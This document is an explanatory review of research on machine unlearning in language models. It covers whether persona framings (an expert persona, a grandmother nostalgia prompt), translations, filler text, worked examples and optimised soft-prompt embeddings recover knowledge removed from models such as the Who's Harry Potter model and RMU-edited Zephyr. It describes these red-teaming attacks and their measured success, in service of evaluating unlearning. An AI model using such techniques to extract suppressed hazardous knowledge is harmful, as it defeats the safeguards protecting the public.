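# Prepended text, optimised prefixes and reframed questions that make unlearned language models answer again

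## What unlearning changes in a model and how recovered answers are measured

Machine unlearning means further training or editing a finished model in a way meant to remove chosen knowledge while keeping the rest. The usual targets are private data, copyrighted books and knowledge that could help someone cause serious harm. A large language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, stores knowledge in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts until the network predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) of its training text well. Nobody can look up a fact among those numbers and delete it, so unlearning has to work indirectly. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed more than 180 papers on unlearning methods. Several research groups have found that an unlearned model may answer again when the same question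 comes after unrelated text or a computed string, or inside a role-play or a story.

Formally, unlearning divides the training data into a forget set, the texts whose knowledge should be removed, and a retain set, the texts whose knowledge should stay. The ideal result is the model that training on the retain set alone would have produced. Retraining a language model this way is almost always impractical. In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) report that Meta's open model Llama-2-7B originally took more than 184,000 GPU hours to train, while their unlearning run took about one. Methods therefore approximate the retrained model without access to it, usually using samples of the two sets.

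### Absent or suppressed

When an unlearned model can no longer name Harry Potter's two best friends, its weights may no longer hold the names, in which case no wording of the question will get better than a guess. Or the weights may still hold the names, but the edit keeps them from reaching the output. The tests in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025) centre on this distinction between removal and suppression. Much of the safety case for unlearning depends on it. Developers can already train a model to refuse dangerous questions, but users can get around those refusals. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, recommended unlearning because a model without the knowledge cannot reveal it even after someone has defeated its refusals, but this argument fails if the knowledge is only suppressed.

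Evidence from inside the model has not settled whether unlearning removes knowledge or hides it. Li and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict the right answer from a model's internal activations, on half of their test questions and tested them on the other half. The probes did only slightly better than chance, and the team concluded that their method did more than mask the information. But they also wrote that the method "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it", since it edits only three layers of the network. The knowledge could also survive in a form that a linear classifier cannot read. When the team trained an unlearned model further on the cybersecurity forget set, its accuracy came back. But those texts contain the subject matter being tested, so the training may have either restored the old knowledge or taught it again.

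When a prompt adds no relevant information, a recovered answer cannot have come from the prompt. For example, if a model answers "Ron and Hermione" to a question about Harry's friends only after a paragraph about rainfall in Norway is placed before it, the names came from the model's weights or from a lucky guess. With enough questions, one can calculate how often guessing succeeds. Correct answers above that rate are evidence that the knowledge survived unlearning, but a wrong answer shows only that this particular prompt did not recover it.

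### Five methods and what they leave in place of the answer

The most obvious way to unlearn is gradient ascent, which runs training backwards by penalising the model each time it correctly predicts the next word of a forbidden text. Eldan and Russinovich report that it worked poorly on the Harry Potter books and suggest a reason. Predicting most words in any book depends on general command of the language. In a passage where Harry introduces himself, for example, penalising the word "Harry" would damage the model's grasp of the phrase "my name is" and do little to its knowledge of the plot.

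NPO is a tamer version of the same idea. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) starts from preference training, in which people mark one of two answers as the better, and keeps only the rejected half. For each unwanted answer the loss compares the probability $\pi_\theta$ that the model now gives it with the probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ that a frozen reference model gives it:

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

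Here β is a positive constant. As the ratio falls towards zero, the loss flattens out, so the updates shrink once the answer has become unlikely, whereas plain gradient ascent keeps lowering the answer's probability until the model collapses. SimNPO, introduced in *Simplicity Prevails* (Fan and colleagues, 2024), drops the reference model, which in their analysis biases the unlearning, and directly penalises the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. Neither method trains the model on a replacement answer, as *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) notes for NPO, so the model outputs whatever the training happens to leave probable.

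Eldan and Russinovich, by contrast, gave the WHP model a replacement for every word. They applied the ideal of the retrained model token by token, using two methods to approximate what a model that had never been trained on the books would predict next. First they trained a copy of the model further on the books and noted which predictions grew stronger, a sign that those predictions depended on the novels. Then they had GPT-4 draw up a dictionary of about 1,500 terms peculiar to the series with generic equivalents ("Hogwarts" became "Mystic Academy") and recorded what the original model predicted after the substitution. Training on the combined predictions teaches the model to continue Harry Potter text as if it were any other fiction. Its output is fluent and generic. When asked to complete the sentence about Harry's two best friends, it answered "a talking cat and a dragon". But in a later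 test by Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, its score on multiple-choice questions about the books fell only from 66.4% to 58.6%.

Gandikota and colleagues' own method, ELM, trains a model to replace what it would write on a forbidden subject with what the original model predicts a novice would write. They give the original model a passage on the subject twice, once under a heading that attributes it to an expert and once under a heading that attributes it to a novice. They raise the probabilities of tokens that are more likely under the novice heading, lower those of tokens that are more likely under the expert heading, and train the model towards the adjusted probabilities. The training updates small matrices added to the early layers. For smaller models, they add a term that rewards fluent text, because without it the output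 on the erased subject becomes gibberish. A typical answer from the trained model reads like bluffing. For example, one ELM model's reply to a technical question about viruses was a vague guess followed by a remark that the topic sounded too dangerous to pursue.

RMU, Li and colleagues' method, changes the model's activations, the intermediate numbers that pass from layer to layer. On text from the forget set, training pushes the activations at one early layer towards a fixed random direction and makes them abnormally large. On text from the retain set, a second term in the training loss keeps the activations where they were in the original model. Later layers keep their old weights, but on forget-set text they receive noise. In *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024) explain why this ruins the answers. If every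 token of a forbidden passage ends up near the same random vector, the internal state no longer depends on the preceding words, and the scores for the next token become close to random. The model then writes wrong or nonsensical text. In Li and colleagues' samples, taken from a test with GCG (an automated search for attack strings), the model repeats a few words and stray letters over and over.

Whether unlearning produces that gibberish depends on the model as well as the method. Gandikota and colleagues used a second language model to score how surprising the unlearned models' text about the erased subjects was, with lower scores meaning more natural text. On Zephyr-7B, a small open chat model used in many of these studies, the original scored 6.0, the ELM version 10.9 and the RMU version 24.8. On Llama-3-8B, the RMU version appeared slightly more fluent than the ELM version, scoring 4.1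 against 4.5, but RMU had also removed far less knowledge there, and accuracy on hazardous biology fell only to 49.4%.

These differences affect what it takes to recover an answer. RMU leaves most of the network unchanged but disturbs the activations that reach it, so a prompt that prevents this disturbance could in principle let the unchanged part work as before. ELM and the Harry Potter method train the model towards particular substitute text, so the model has to be made to give the original answer instead of that text.

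### WMDP and its two scoring methods

Most of the figures on recovered answers come from WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a benchmark of 3,668 multiple-choice questions that Li and colleagues published along with RMU. It has 1,273 questions on biology and 1,987 on cybersecurity. The rest are on chemistry, which their unlearning experiments did not cover. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. Because publishing truly hazardous information would be dangerous, the questions test knowledge that is closely related to it or a precursor to it. The team also wrote 122 biology questions that they considered too sensitive to publish. Zephyr-7B scored about as well on these as on the public set, both before and after unlearning, which is some evidence that the public questions are a good proxy for hazardous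 knowledge.

Each question has four options, so blind guessing yields 25%. A successful unlearning method should bring the score down near that figure while leaving the score on MMLU, a broad examination in school and university subjects, where it was. On Zephyr-7B the published results look like this:

| Measured by | Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Original | 63.7% | 44.0% | 58.1% |
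| Li and colleagues | RMU | 31.2% | 28.2% | 57.1% |
| Gandikota and colleagues | Original | 64.4% | 44.3% | 58.5% |
| Gandikota and colleagues | RMU | 30.5% | 27.3% | 57.5% |
| Gandikota and colleagues | ELM | 29.7% | 27.2% | 56.6% |

Li and colleagues obtained these scores by comparing the probabilities that the model assigned to the letters A, B, C and D as its next token and counting the most probable letter as its answer. This letter-probability scoring takes little compute and is exactly repeatable. For those reasons, *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) used it in place of an existing attack's free-text judging. Text scoring instead lets the model write a reply and takes the answer from that text.

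Letter-probability scoring and text scoring can give very different results for an unlearned model. Letter-probability scoring takes whichever of the four answer letters ranks highest, even if all four are very improbable and the model would write only noise if left to generate text. Such a model scores about 25% by chance. Text scoring normally counts a reply without a recognisable answer as wrong, so the same model may score close to zero, and a prompt that merely gets it to write a letter again could raise its score to 25% without recovering any knowledge. However, users of an ordinary chatbot see text, not letter rankings. Letter-probability scoring is therefore more sensitive to leftover knowledge, while text scoring is closer to measuring what someone could actually get out of the model.

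### How large a change has to be

A model that guesses blindly will rarely score exactly 25%. For n questions the standard error, the typical distance between its score and the chance level, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25\times 0.75}{n}}$$

The standard error of a random guesser's score is about 1.2 percentage points on the 1,273 biology questions and 1.0 on the 1,987 cybersecurity questions. Roughly one guesser in twenty will score more than two standard errors from the expected value, so a shift of a point or two after a change of prompt means little. The 0.8-point difference between RMU and ELM on biology in the table is also weak evidence for ranking one above the other, since the two teams' scores for the unedited Zephyr-7B differ by almost as much.

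RMU's 31.2% on biology, however, is about five standard errors above the 25% expected from random guessing, which is too large a gap to be luck. Part of the gap may come from answer options whose wording makes the correct one easier to guess.

Small gains are even less reliable when a researcher tries many prompts and reports the best result. If a model that knows none of the answers guesses independently under each of twenty filler texts, the best of the twenty scores will on average be a little over two percentage points above chance on the biology questions. A fairer figure is the average over all the prompts, or the winning prompt's score on a fresh set of questions.

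### Recovery share

Raw gains are hard to compare across models, since one model may have lost thirty points through unlearning and another fifteen. The recovery share puts them on a common scale:

$$\text{recovery share}=\frac{\text{accuracy with changed prompt}-\text{unlearned accuracy}}{\text{original accuracy}-\text{unlearned accuracy}}$$

Suppose a model scores 65% before unlearning and 30% afterwards, but the unlearned model scores 51% when unrelated text precedes each question. It lost 35 points and regained 21, so its recovery share is 21/35, or 60%. A share of zero means the changed prompt had no effect on the score, and 100% means it reversed the whole measured effect of unlearning.

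The formula uses the original model's accuracy on the ordinary prompt, which assumes that the changed prompt would not have affected that model's score. This assumption is often doubtful. A long stretch of irrelevant text may distract any model. If it had lowered the original model's accuracy in the example from 65% to 58%, then 58% would be the fair ceiling and the share would rise to 21/28, or 75%. A prompt that helps every model would instead make the share too high, because general improvement would be counted as recovered knowledge. The remedy is to run the changed prompt on the original model too.

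The recovery share is also more sensitive to noise when unlearning lowered the score by less. Li and colleagues found that RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's score by 15.8 points on cybersecurity and 32.5 on biology. A one-point chance difference in the recovered score therefore moves the share by about six percentage points on cybersecurity and three on biology.

The share also does not reflect damage elsewhere in the model. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that NPO lowered Zephyr-7B's cybersecurity score from 44.6% to 24.5% and its MMLU score from 58.6% to 25.1%. Both final scores are close to what guessing would give on four-option questions, so the model had lost its ability to answer multiple-choice questions on any subject. This was one comparison run, and a gentler one might have turned out differently. If no prompt restored such a model's answers, its recovery share would be zero, the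 same as for a model from which unlearning had removed only the hazardous knowledge.

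## Persona and nostalgia prompts put to the Who's Harry Potter model

When Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues wrote *Soft Prompt Threats* (2024), the only publicly downloadable unlearned language model they knew of was the Who's Harry Potter (WHP) model, which Eldan and Russinovich had released the year before. Much of the early work on recovering answers therefore used it. The model is small and dates from 2023, so these experiments don't show how later methods or larger models behave. They did show how much the choice of test can affect whether a model appears to have unlearned something.

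### Training away the books' vocabulary

Eldan and Russinovich worked with 2.1 million tokens of the novels and another million tokens of synthetic discussions, blog posts and encyclopedia-style entries about them. They chose each token's substitute with a formula that combines the dictionary with the copy trained further on the books. Let $v_{\text{sub}}$ be the scores that the original model gives to all possible next tokens once the dictionary has replaced the Harry Potter terms, and $v_{\text{book}}$ the scores from the book-trained copy on the real text. The substitute is the token with the highest value of

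$$v_{\text{sub}}-\alpha\,\max\left(0,\;v_{\text{book}}-v_{\text{sub}}\right)$$

where α is a positive constant. A token loses points if the book-trained copy scores it higher, and otherwise keeps its score.

During the final training, the model's input was still the real text, and only the targets changed. In one passage, for example, the names Hermione and Ron have already appeared, and the target is "Jack" where the book has "Harry". The training lowered the probability of the series' own words in the contexts where they normally appear. Most of the forgetting came from the dictionary. Without it, the training had no effect on prompts as basic as the one about Harry's two best friends. The dictionary alone could match the final result on Harry Potter, but the model lost more on general benchmarks.

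To measure the result they had GPT-4 write 300 prompts, each based on a random 300-word chunk of the books. A typical prompt is an unfinished sentence with a hint in it, such as one about a scar or a three-headed dog. GPT-4 then read each completion and graded it from 0 to 3. Grade 3 means that the completion contains a name or detail that is unique to the series and absent from the prompt. Grade 2 means that it contains something typical of the series, such as wizards, that the prompt did not suggest. Grade 1 is for what might be a lucky guess and grade 0 for no sign of familiarity. Only the top two grades count towards the Familiarity score:

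$$\text{Familiarity}=\frac{n_3+0.2\,n_2}{N}$$

Here $n_3$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of completions with grades 3 and 2, and $N$ is the total number of completions. If 5 completions in 100 name something from the books and 20 more contain only generic wizardry, the score is 0.09. A model that reveals no details from the books but writes generic fantasy in 45 of 100 completions also scores 0.09, so a small positive score does not necessarily mean that any knowledge of the plot survived.

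By this measure the model fell from 0.290 to 0.007, while its scores on general benchmarks dropped by about two and a half percentage points at most. Eldan and Russinovich also looked at the model's token probabilities, which showed less even forgetting. After the words "Harry Potter studies", the probability of "magic" went from 22% to zero. But in a sentence about a scar in the Defence Against the Dark Arts class, the token that begins "forehead" still had a probability of 19%, down from 100%. The most probable word was now "hand", so someone reading only the model's top choice would not see that the right answer was still a candidate.

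The two researchers also reported a few leaks. When asked for famous fictional schools, the model listed Hogwarts, though it credited the school to a "Harry Hex" series. It also correctly completed a sentence about the wizarding insult for people with non-magical parents. The researchers considered this the sort of knowledge found on Wikipedia, and guessed that it survived because their forget set did not cover the world around the books, such as the merchandise and the theme park. That guess is reasonable for Hogwarts but less so for the insult, which appears in the novels. They had also found GPT-4's grading inaccurate and read the final model's completions by hand. They argued that checking an unlearned model is adversarial work like jailbreaking (writing prompts that get round a chatbot's refusals), and they published the model so that others could challenge it.

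### An expert persona and a forgotten childhood

In *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested the WHP model on plain prompts and measured a Familiarity score of about 0.09. This was 77% below the original model's score, which puts the original at about 0.39. Eldan and Russinovich's figures amount to a drop of nearly 98%. Using a different version of GPT-4 as grader may explain some of the difference.

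The next test added two framings before the prompts, both modelled on jailbreaks that had worked against Llama-2 models. One tells the model that it knows everything about the Harry Potter books. In the other, a user asks for help because they have begun to forget the details of the books, which their grandmother used to read aloud. Neither framing mentions a character, place or event beyond the title of the series, so neither could have supplied an answer. The framings modestly increased Familiarity, both in absolute terms and relative to the original model under the same framing. It is unclear why they helped. Perhaps a personal request is less like the book text and articles on which the model learned its substitutes, so the training has less effect on the answer.

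Lynch and colleagues also placed material about the series in the prompt, either the opening lines of the first novel or a summary by GPT-4. Familiarity rose again, but this is weaker evidence of surviving knowledge because the model could have copied names from the prompt. Even the short summary names Hogwarts, Ron, Hermione and Voldemort, and the long one adds Dumbledore and the Muggles. The team tried to keep the answers to the test prompts out of the summaries, and the grader's instructions exclude names that appear in the prompt. But if the grader received only the test sentence, without the summary, it could have counted a copied name as a sign of familiarity.

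The WHP model scored below the original under every one of these prompts. Telling the original model to act as if it had never heard of Harry Potter lowered its score, but not as far as the WHP model's, so a simple instruction could not have produced the same effect as the training. Further training restored far more of the WHP model's score than any prompt did, bringing it close to the original's after 8,000 sentences (about a tenth of the series) from the first three novels. However, such training also teaches vocabulary that raises the test score.

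All five members of the team later contributed to a larger study, *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024), which gives numbers for some of the same prompts. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues apparently trained fresh copies by the WHP method. They did a main run and a second run that updated only small added matrices ("low-rank" in the table). They used the grandmother framing but not the expert persona.

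| Prompt | Original model, Familiarity | WHP method, main run | WHP method, low-rank run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.533 | 0.044 | 0.071 |
| Grandmother framing | 0.463 | 0.059 | 0.116 |
| Summary of the series | 0.575 | 0.071 | 0.085 |
| Opening lines of the first novel | 0.705 | 0.037 | 0.062 |
| Translated into Spanish | 0.683 | 0.040 | 0.041 |

The grandmother framing brought back very little of what the model had unlearned. In the main run it raised the score by 0.015, a little over twice the combined standard error. Unlearning had lowered the score by 0.489, so the framing recovered about 3% of the loss. The framing also lowered the original model's score, but the share recovered is still under 4% when that lower score is used as the ceiling. In the low-rank run the share is about 10%.

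Some results in the table also differ from the earlier ones. Lynch and colleagues found that the opening lines raised the WHP model's Familiarity, but here they lowered it slightly in both runs. They also reported large drops for both models in Spanish and Russian, but in the later study the original model scored higher in Spanish than in English. It is hard to believe that a mostly English model learned the books better in Spanish. Largely the same people used the same metric and got opposite results, which suggests that differences of a few hundredths depend on details of the set-up as much as on what the model retains.

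Sheshadri and colleagues were mainly interested in a defence, latent adversarial training, which they added to a variant of the WHP method that trains the model towards the generic text and away from the original. An adversary disturbs the model's activations to make the real Harry Potter text more likely, and the model is trained to keep producing the generic text. In the main run, this lowered Familiarity from 0.116 to 0.039 under the summary prompt and from 0.066 to 0.034 under the grandmother framing. It also lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 percentage points. In the low-rank run, where the team also changed how they limited the disturbances, Familiarity fell only from 0.130 to 0.119 and from 0.052 to 0.050, so the benefit depended heavily on how they trained. They measured the benefit by Familiarity, which is a problem if Familiarity misses much of the Harry Potter knowledge left in the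 model.

### The same model on trivia questions

Lynch and colleagues had GPT-4 create 1,239 trivia questions about Harry Potter and put them to the WHP model and the original without any special framing. In one version the models wrote short answers, which GPT-4 marked right or wrong, and in the other they chose between two answers labelled A and B. The large gap between the models shrank to a small one on the choice questions, and the WHP model did slightly better than the original on the short answers.

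The choice result follows from how the training worked. To score well on Familiarity, a model must write words that belong to the series and are not in the prompt, and the training made those words improbable. To answer a choice question, it only has to write "A" or "B". There was no reason for the training to change the probabilities of these letters, and whatever the model uses to connect an owl with the name Hedwig could still guide the choice between them. Lynch and colleagues proposed this explanation, and had chosen trivia because they suspected that Familiarity especially favoured the WHP method.

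Their tests of related domains fit the same account. Familiarity also fell in four of the five, including English mythology and the making of the Harry Potter films, which share some of the books' vocabulary. The measurements are rough because each domain had at most 50 prompts, but they suggest that the training did more to suppress a style of writing broadly than to remove the contents of the seven novels.

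The explanation works less well for the short answers. "Hedwig" is as specific to the series as any word in it, so a model that has learned to avoid such words should fail to produce it too. Lynch and colleagues' other reason is that the model was trained on continuing text, which is a different task from answering questions. That may be right, but another team's results make it doubtful that the short answers survived so well.

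Schwinn and colleagues put 55 simple questions to both models and checked each reply for the correct keyword. The original model answered 19 correctly (34.5%) and the WHP model only 2 (3.6%). In their examples, the WHP model names Harry's best friends as Sarah and Tom and places Hermione in *The Hunger Games*. This is hard to reconcile with equal performance on short answers. Many of these questions do not contain the words "Harry Potter", which may have made the model more likely to answer from another book, and a keyword search can be stricter than GPT-4's judgement. These explanations are guesses, because nobody has run either set of questions under the other team's conditions.

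The evidence that knowledge survived unlearning is stronger for multiple-choice questions. Gandikota and colleagues also found only a small drop on these, using different questions and four options instead of two. Some questions may need little knowledge, though. In the easy version of Lynch and colleagues' test, the wrong answers were less plausible and less closely related to the series, so a model could sometimes pick the answer that sounded right. Their hard version provides better evidence because its wrong answers were closer to the Harry Potter world.

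They also trained linear probes on the models' activations. On easy questions, a probe identified the right choice as accurately from the WHP model as from the original, and more accurately than the original model itself answered. On hard questions, probing was somewhat less accurate on the WHP model than on the original. Li and colleagues' probes did barely better than chance on their RMU model, so the WHP method seems to have left much more of the internal information readable. On the easy questions, though, the probe too may have detected little more than which answer sounded like Harry Potter.

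### Optimised vectors in place of words

A language model converts each token of a prompt into a list of numbers, called its embedding. Schwinn and colleagues added embeddings that correspond to no word, which a framing in ordinary language cannot do, and adjusted them until the model began its reply with a confident opening such as "Yes, the dog's name is". The opening they targeted never included the answer. The method requires access to the model's weights, so it can be used against downloadable models but cannot be typed into a chatbot.

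The best version of the attack recovered the correct answer for 30.9% of the questions, close to the original model's 34.5%. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the original model had one attempt at each question, whereas a question counted as solved by the attack if the answer appeared at any stage of the adjustment. The 30.9% also includes answers decoded from the model's intermediate layers, which an ordinary user would not see. With the final layer alone, the figure was 25.5%. A fair comparison would give the original model the same number of attempts.

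A simpler experiment in the same study shows how much repetition matters. The team asked the WHP model each question 100 times, drawing each token at random from the ten most probable instead of always taking the most probable one. The model answered 27.8% of the questions correctly at least once, almost as many as with the attack, although a single attempt succeeded only 3.6% of the time on average. Combining this sampling with the optimised embeddings raised the figure to 38.2%, above the original model's score from one attempt.

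The sampling figures also give some indication of what the model retained. If every question had the same 3.6% chance of success on each attempt, 100 attempts would solve about 97% of them, but nearly three quarters never produced a correct answer. The successes were therefore concentrated on a minority of questions, as one would expect if the training had left some facts within reach, like the forehead in the earlier example, and made others much harder to recover. The method cannot show whether those other facts were gone, or whether the original model had ever known them.

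Chen, Szyller and colleagues raised a more basic objection to optimised embeddings in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*. Using the WHP benchmark, among others, they showed that a sufficiently strong auditor can use such embeddings to make a model output any information. An embedding has thousands of adjustable numbers, so optimisation may encode the answer in the prompt instead of extracting it from the model. This would invalidate a test that optimised for the answer itself.

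The objection applies less to Schwinn and colleagues' test, because they optimised only for the confident opening. They also tuned a single set of embeddings on a quarter of the questions and tried it on the rest, where it still produced correct answers to 28.6%, again counting every attempt. Embeddings tuned on questions about other characters could hardly have contained the name of Hagrid's spider, and a model with no knowledge of the books would be unlikely to guess "Aragog".

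## Rephrased questions and worked examples: a reported tenfold rise and the objection to it

Optimised embeddings require access to a model's weights. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) used only ordinary text. They tested models that had unlearned biology and cybersecurity rather than a series of novels, and they report that simple changes to a question can raise accuracy more than tenfold. The figure is correct, but it comes from a model that had almost stopped giving readable answers and then resumed.

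### Two models, two methods and 42 prompts

Doshi and Stickland applied two unlearning methods, RMU and LLMU, to two chat models, Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Yao, Xu and Liu (2023) introduced LLMU in *Large Language Model Unlearning*. It combines gradient ascent on the unwanted text with a term that keeps the model's predictions on ordinary text close to those of the original model. Yao and colleagues also trained their models to give unrelated replies to unwanted questions, which they thought helped keep the language coherent. Doshi and Stickland left that part out because it suits question-and-answer data better than articles.

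Without the loss term that trains the model to give random answers, LLMU gives it nothing to write in place of the unwanted text. Even with that term, the models mostly produced whitespace, nonsense or a single repeated character. Yao and colleagues said they expected this because the training included no examples of good answers.

For the biology and cybersecurity subjects of WMDP, Doshi and Stickland used the published RMU version of Zephyr and trained the other unlearned models themselves. They also built a dataset from Wikipedia articles in biology categories and their subcategories. They kept stray articles, such as biographies of biologists, because the dataset represents a case in which a developer wants to remove a whole field and has only untidy data. They tested these models on ten biology-related subjects from MMLU, including virology and nutrition.

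They list 25 ways of changing a question. They rewrote questions as conversations or poems, replaced terms with variables such as X and Y, translated questions into eleven languages, and added filler text in Latin, English or Hindi. They also replaced jargon with plain words because they suspected that technical vocabulary triggered the unlearned behaviour. Some prompts combined filler with a conversation or poem. The poem version of a harmless question about dental X-rays begins "Amidst the dental realm, where shadows play" and leaves the four options unchanged.

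Another set of prompts put five worked examples before the real question. These were multiple-choice questions with their answers, taken from one of 17 other MMLU subjects, such as law, physics or marketing. They show the model what a reply should look like but contain little or no information about the subject being tested.

### Where the tenfold rise comes from

For each unlearned model, Doshi and Stickland report the accuracy on the ordinary prompt and the highest accuracy that any changed prompt achieved:

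| Test | Model and method | Before unlearning | Unlearned | Best changed prompt | Factor | Which prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology (MMLU) | Zephyr, LLMU | 64.6% | 7.4% | 25.9% | 3.5 | Five physics examples |
| | Zephyr, RMU | 64.6% | 9.7% | 29.8% | 3.1 | Telugu translation |
| | Llama-3, LLMU | 69.6% | 11.7% | 39.6% | 3.4 | Five chemistry examples |
| | Llama-3, RMU | 69.6% | 13.6% | 37.6% | 2.8 | Five jurisprudence examples |
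| WMDP biology | Zephyr, LLMU | 66.3% | 18.5% | 25.4% | 1.4 | Bengali translation |
| | Zephyr, RMU | 66.3% | 14.6% | 29.3% | 2.0 | Hindi translation |
| | Llama-3, LLMU | 71.0% | 3.0% | 37.4% | 12.5 | Hindi translation |
| | Llama-3, RMU | 71.0% | 10.8% | 21.3% | 2.0 | Five elementary maths examples |
| WMDP cybersecurity | Zephyr, LLMU | 42.0% | 14.3% | 14.3% | 1.0 | None better than the ordinary prompt |
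| | Zephyr, RMU | 42.0% | 10.6% | 24.1% | 2.3 | Five law examples |
| | Llama-3, LLMU | 46.6% | 1.0% | 17.8% | 18.5 | Farsi translation |
| | Llama-3, RMU | 46.6% | 6.0% | 16.4% | 2.7 | Technical terms removed |

Only two of the twelve results exceed a factor of ten, and both come from Llama-3 with LLMU and translated questions. The largest factor for RMU is about three.

Accuracy can rise tenfold only if it starts below 10%, far under the 25% expected from guessing. A model that chose a letter every time would almost never score that low unless it systematically avoided the right answers. These models did because Doshi and Stickland used text scoring, counting any output other than an option as wrong. They also report accuracy among only the replies in which the model output an option, as opposed to "a random character" in the words of their November 2024 version. Dividing the overall accuracy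 by the accuracy among those replies gives the share of replies that contained an option.

For Llama-3 with LLMU on WMDP biology, the share of readable replies was 3.0/59.4, or about 5%, which is roughly 64 of the 1,273 questions. With the questions in Hindi, the share was 37.4/48.6, or about 77%. Readable replies became about fifteen times as common, while the accuracy among them fell from 59.4% to 48.6%, so more frequent answering accounts for the entire twelvefold rise in overall accuracy. On cybersecurity, the share of readable replies also rose, from about 2% to 38%, while the accuracy among them fell from 51.4% to 46.8%.

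The way Doshi and Stickland chose their models made low starting scores likely. They adjusted the training until a model scored below 20% on the unlearned subject, above 50% on MMLU and above 5 on MT-Bench, which tests how well a chatbot follows instructions. A model that had lost the knowledge but still chose a letter every time would score about 25% and fail the first condition, so their choice favoured models that often gave no readable answer. The Llama-3 model with the twelvefold rise was also damaged more widely, as its MMLU score fell from 65.1% to 51.2% and its MT-Bench score from 8.07 to 5.17.

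### The answer-format objection

Jang and colleagues developed the objection in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*. They tested the same published RMU version of Zephyr with most of the same rewordings, and counted a reply as readable only if the next token was exactly A, B, C or D. About 40% of the replies to the ordinary questions passed, and about 40% of those were right. If the other 60% are scored as guesses, the overall accuracy is

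$$0.4\times 40\%+0.6\times 25\%=31\%$$

Their unrounded figures (36.9% readable, of which 38.7% were right) give 30.1%, and letter-probability scoring gave 30.2%. The two agree because the top-ranked letter was right on 25.2% of the questions with unreadable replies, close to the assumed 25%. For this model, there is no sign that the unreadable text hid answers the model could still rank correctly.

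The same model scores 14.3% when unreadable replies count as wrong. A prompt that only made it write a letter every time could therefore double its score to about 30%. Doshi and Stickland found almost exactly this rise for this model, from 14.6% to 29.3%, when they translated the questions into Hindi. In Jang and colleagues' tests, questions rewritten as conversations gave a score of 9.4% by text and 28.9% by letter probability. The better of two sets of Hindi translations gave 17.6% by text and 30.1% by letter probability.

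The objection does not apply to every method. About 90% of an ELM model's replies were readable, but only about 30% were correct. Putting unrelated Hindi text before the question raised its accuracy far above what formatting could explain. Jang and colleagues did not test LLMU, the method behind the tenfold figure. They found five worked examples ineffective, but they took those examples from WMDP biology itself. The added biology questions might increase the disturbance that RMU causes, which questions about law probably would not do.

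Applying the same 25% credit to Doshi and Stickland's results shows how much of each gain remains. In each cell, the first figure is for the ordinary prompt and the second is for the best changed prompt. The shares and credited scores are calculated from the published accuracies. Those for the MMLU biology test are approximate because they come from averages over ten subjects.

| Test | Model and method | Readable replies | Right among readable | Score with 25% credit |
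|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology (MMLU) | Zephyr, LLMU | 16% → 48% | 47.2% → 53.5% | 28.5% → 38.8% |
| | Zephyr, RMU | 25% → 96% | 38.6% → 31.2% | 28.4% → 30.9% |
| | Llama-3, LLMU | 20% → 62% | 57.2% → 64.3% | 31.6% → 49.2% |
| | Llama-3, RMU | 40% → 89% | 34.2% → 42.4% | 28.7% → 40.4% |
| WMDP biology | Zephyr, LLMU | 27% → 76% | 68.9% → 33.3% | 36.8% → 31.3% |
| | Zephyr, RMU | 37% → 91% | 39.1% → 32.1% | 30.3% → 31.5% |
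| | Llama-3, LLMU | 5% → 77% | 59.4% → 48.6% | 26.7% → 43.2% |
| | Llama-3, RMU | 36% → 70% | 29.6% → 30.4% | 26.7% → 28.8% |
| WMDP cybersecurity | Zephyr, RMU | 27% → 65% | 39.8% → 37.3% | 28.9% → 32.9% |
| | Llama-3, LLMU | 2% → 38% | 51.4% → 46.8% | 25.5% → 33.3% |
| | Llama-3, RMU | 18% → 60% | 33.6% → 27.4% | 26.5% → 26.4% |

The objection accounts for nearly all of the reported gains for RMU on WMDP. Three of the four shrink to about two points or less, and picking the best of up to 42 prompts could easily produce gains that small by chance. The fourth, a four-point gain for Zephyr on cybersecurity, is harder to attribute to chance. For Llama-3 with LLMU, the twelvefold rise on WMDP biology becomes a much smaller one, from 26.7% to 43.2%, but this is still a recovery share of about 37%.

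Doshi and Stickland chose each best prompt by overall accuracy, so another prompt might score higher once unreadable replies get credit. Their November 2024 version excluded any prompt under which fewer than 35% of the readable answers were right, and some of the best prompts it reported were different. For Zephyr with LLMU on WMDP biology, the best prompt in that version was the plain-word version of the questions, which scores 37.9% with credit for unreadable replies. The fall to 31.3% in the table therefore comes from which prompt they reported.

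Under the 35% rule, Llama-3 with RMU counted as having unlearned both WMDP subjects. The later version dropped the rule and relied on a statistical test of whether the readable answers were random. This test cannot show that a changed prompt helped, because the answers to the ordinary prompt may already have been better than chance. On cybersecurity, for example, 33.6% of this model's readable answers were right with the ordinary prompt and 27.4% with the best changed one.

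### Knowledge or easier questions

In Jang and colleagues' test, 38.7% of the readable answers from the RMU version of Zephyr were right. There were about 470 such answers, so random guessing would have a standard error of 2.0 points. The result is almost seven standard errors above chance, so the answers cannot all be guesses. Jang and colleagues first take the figure as support for Doshi and Stickland's view that unlearning suppresses knowledge at the output, but they conclude that RMU removes knowledge robustly.

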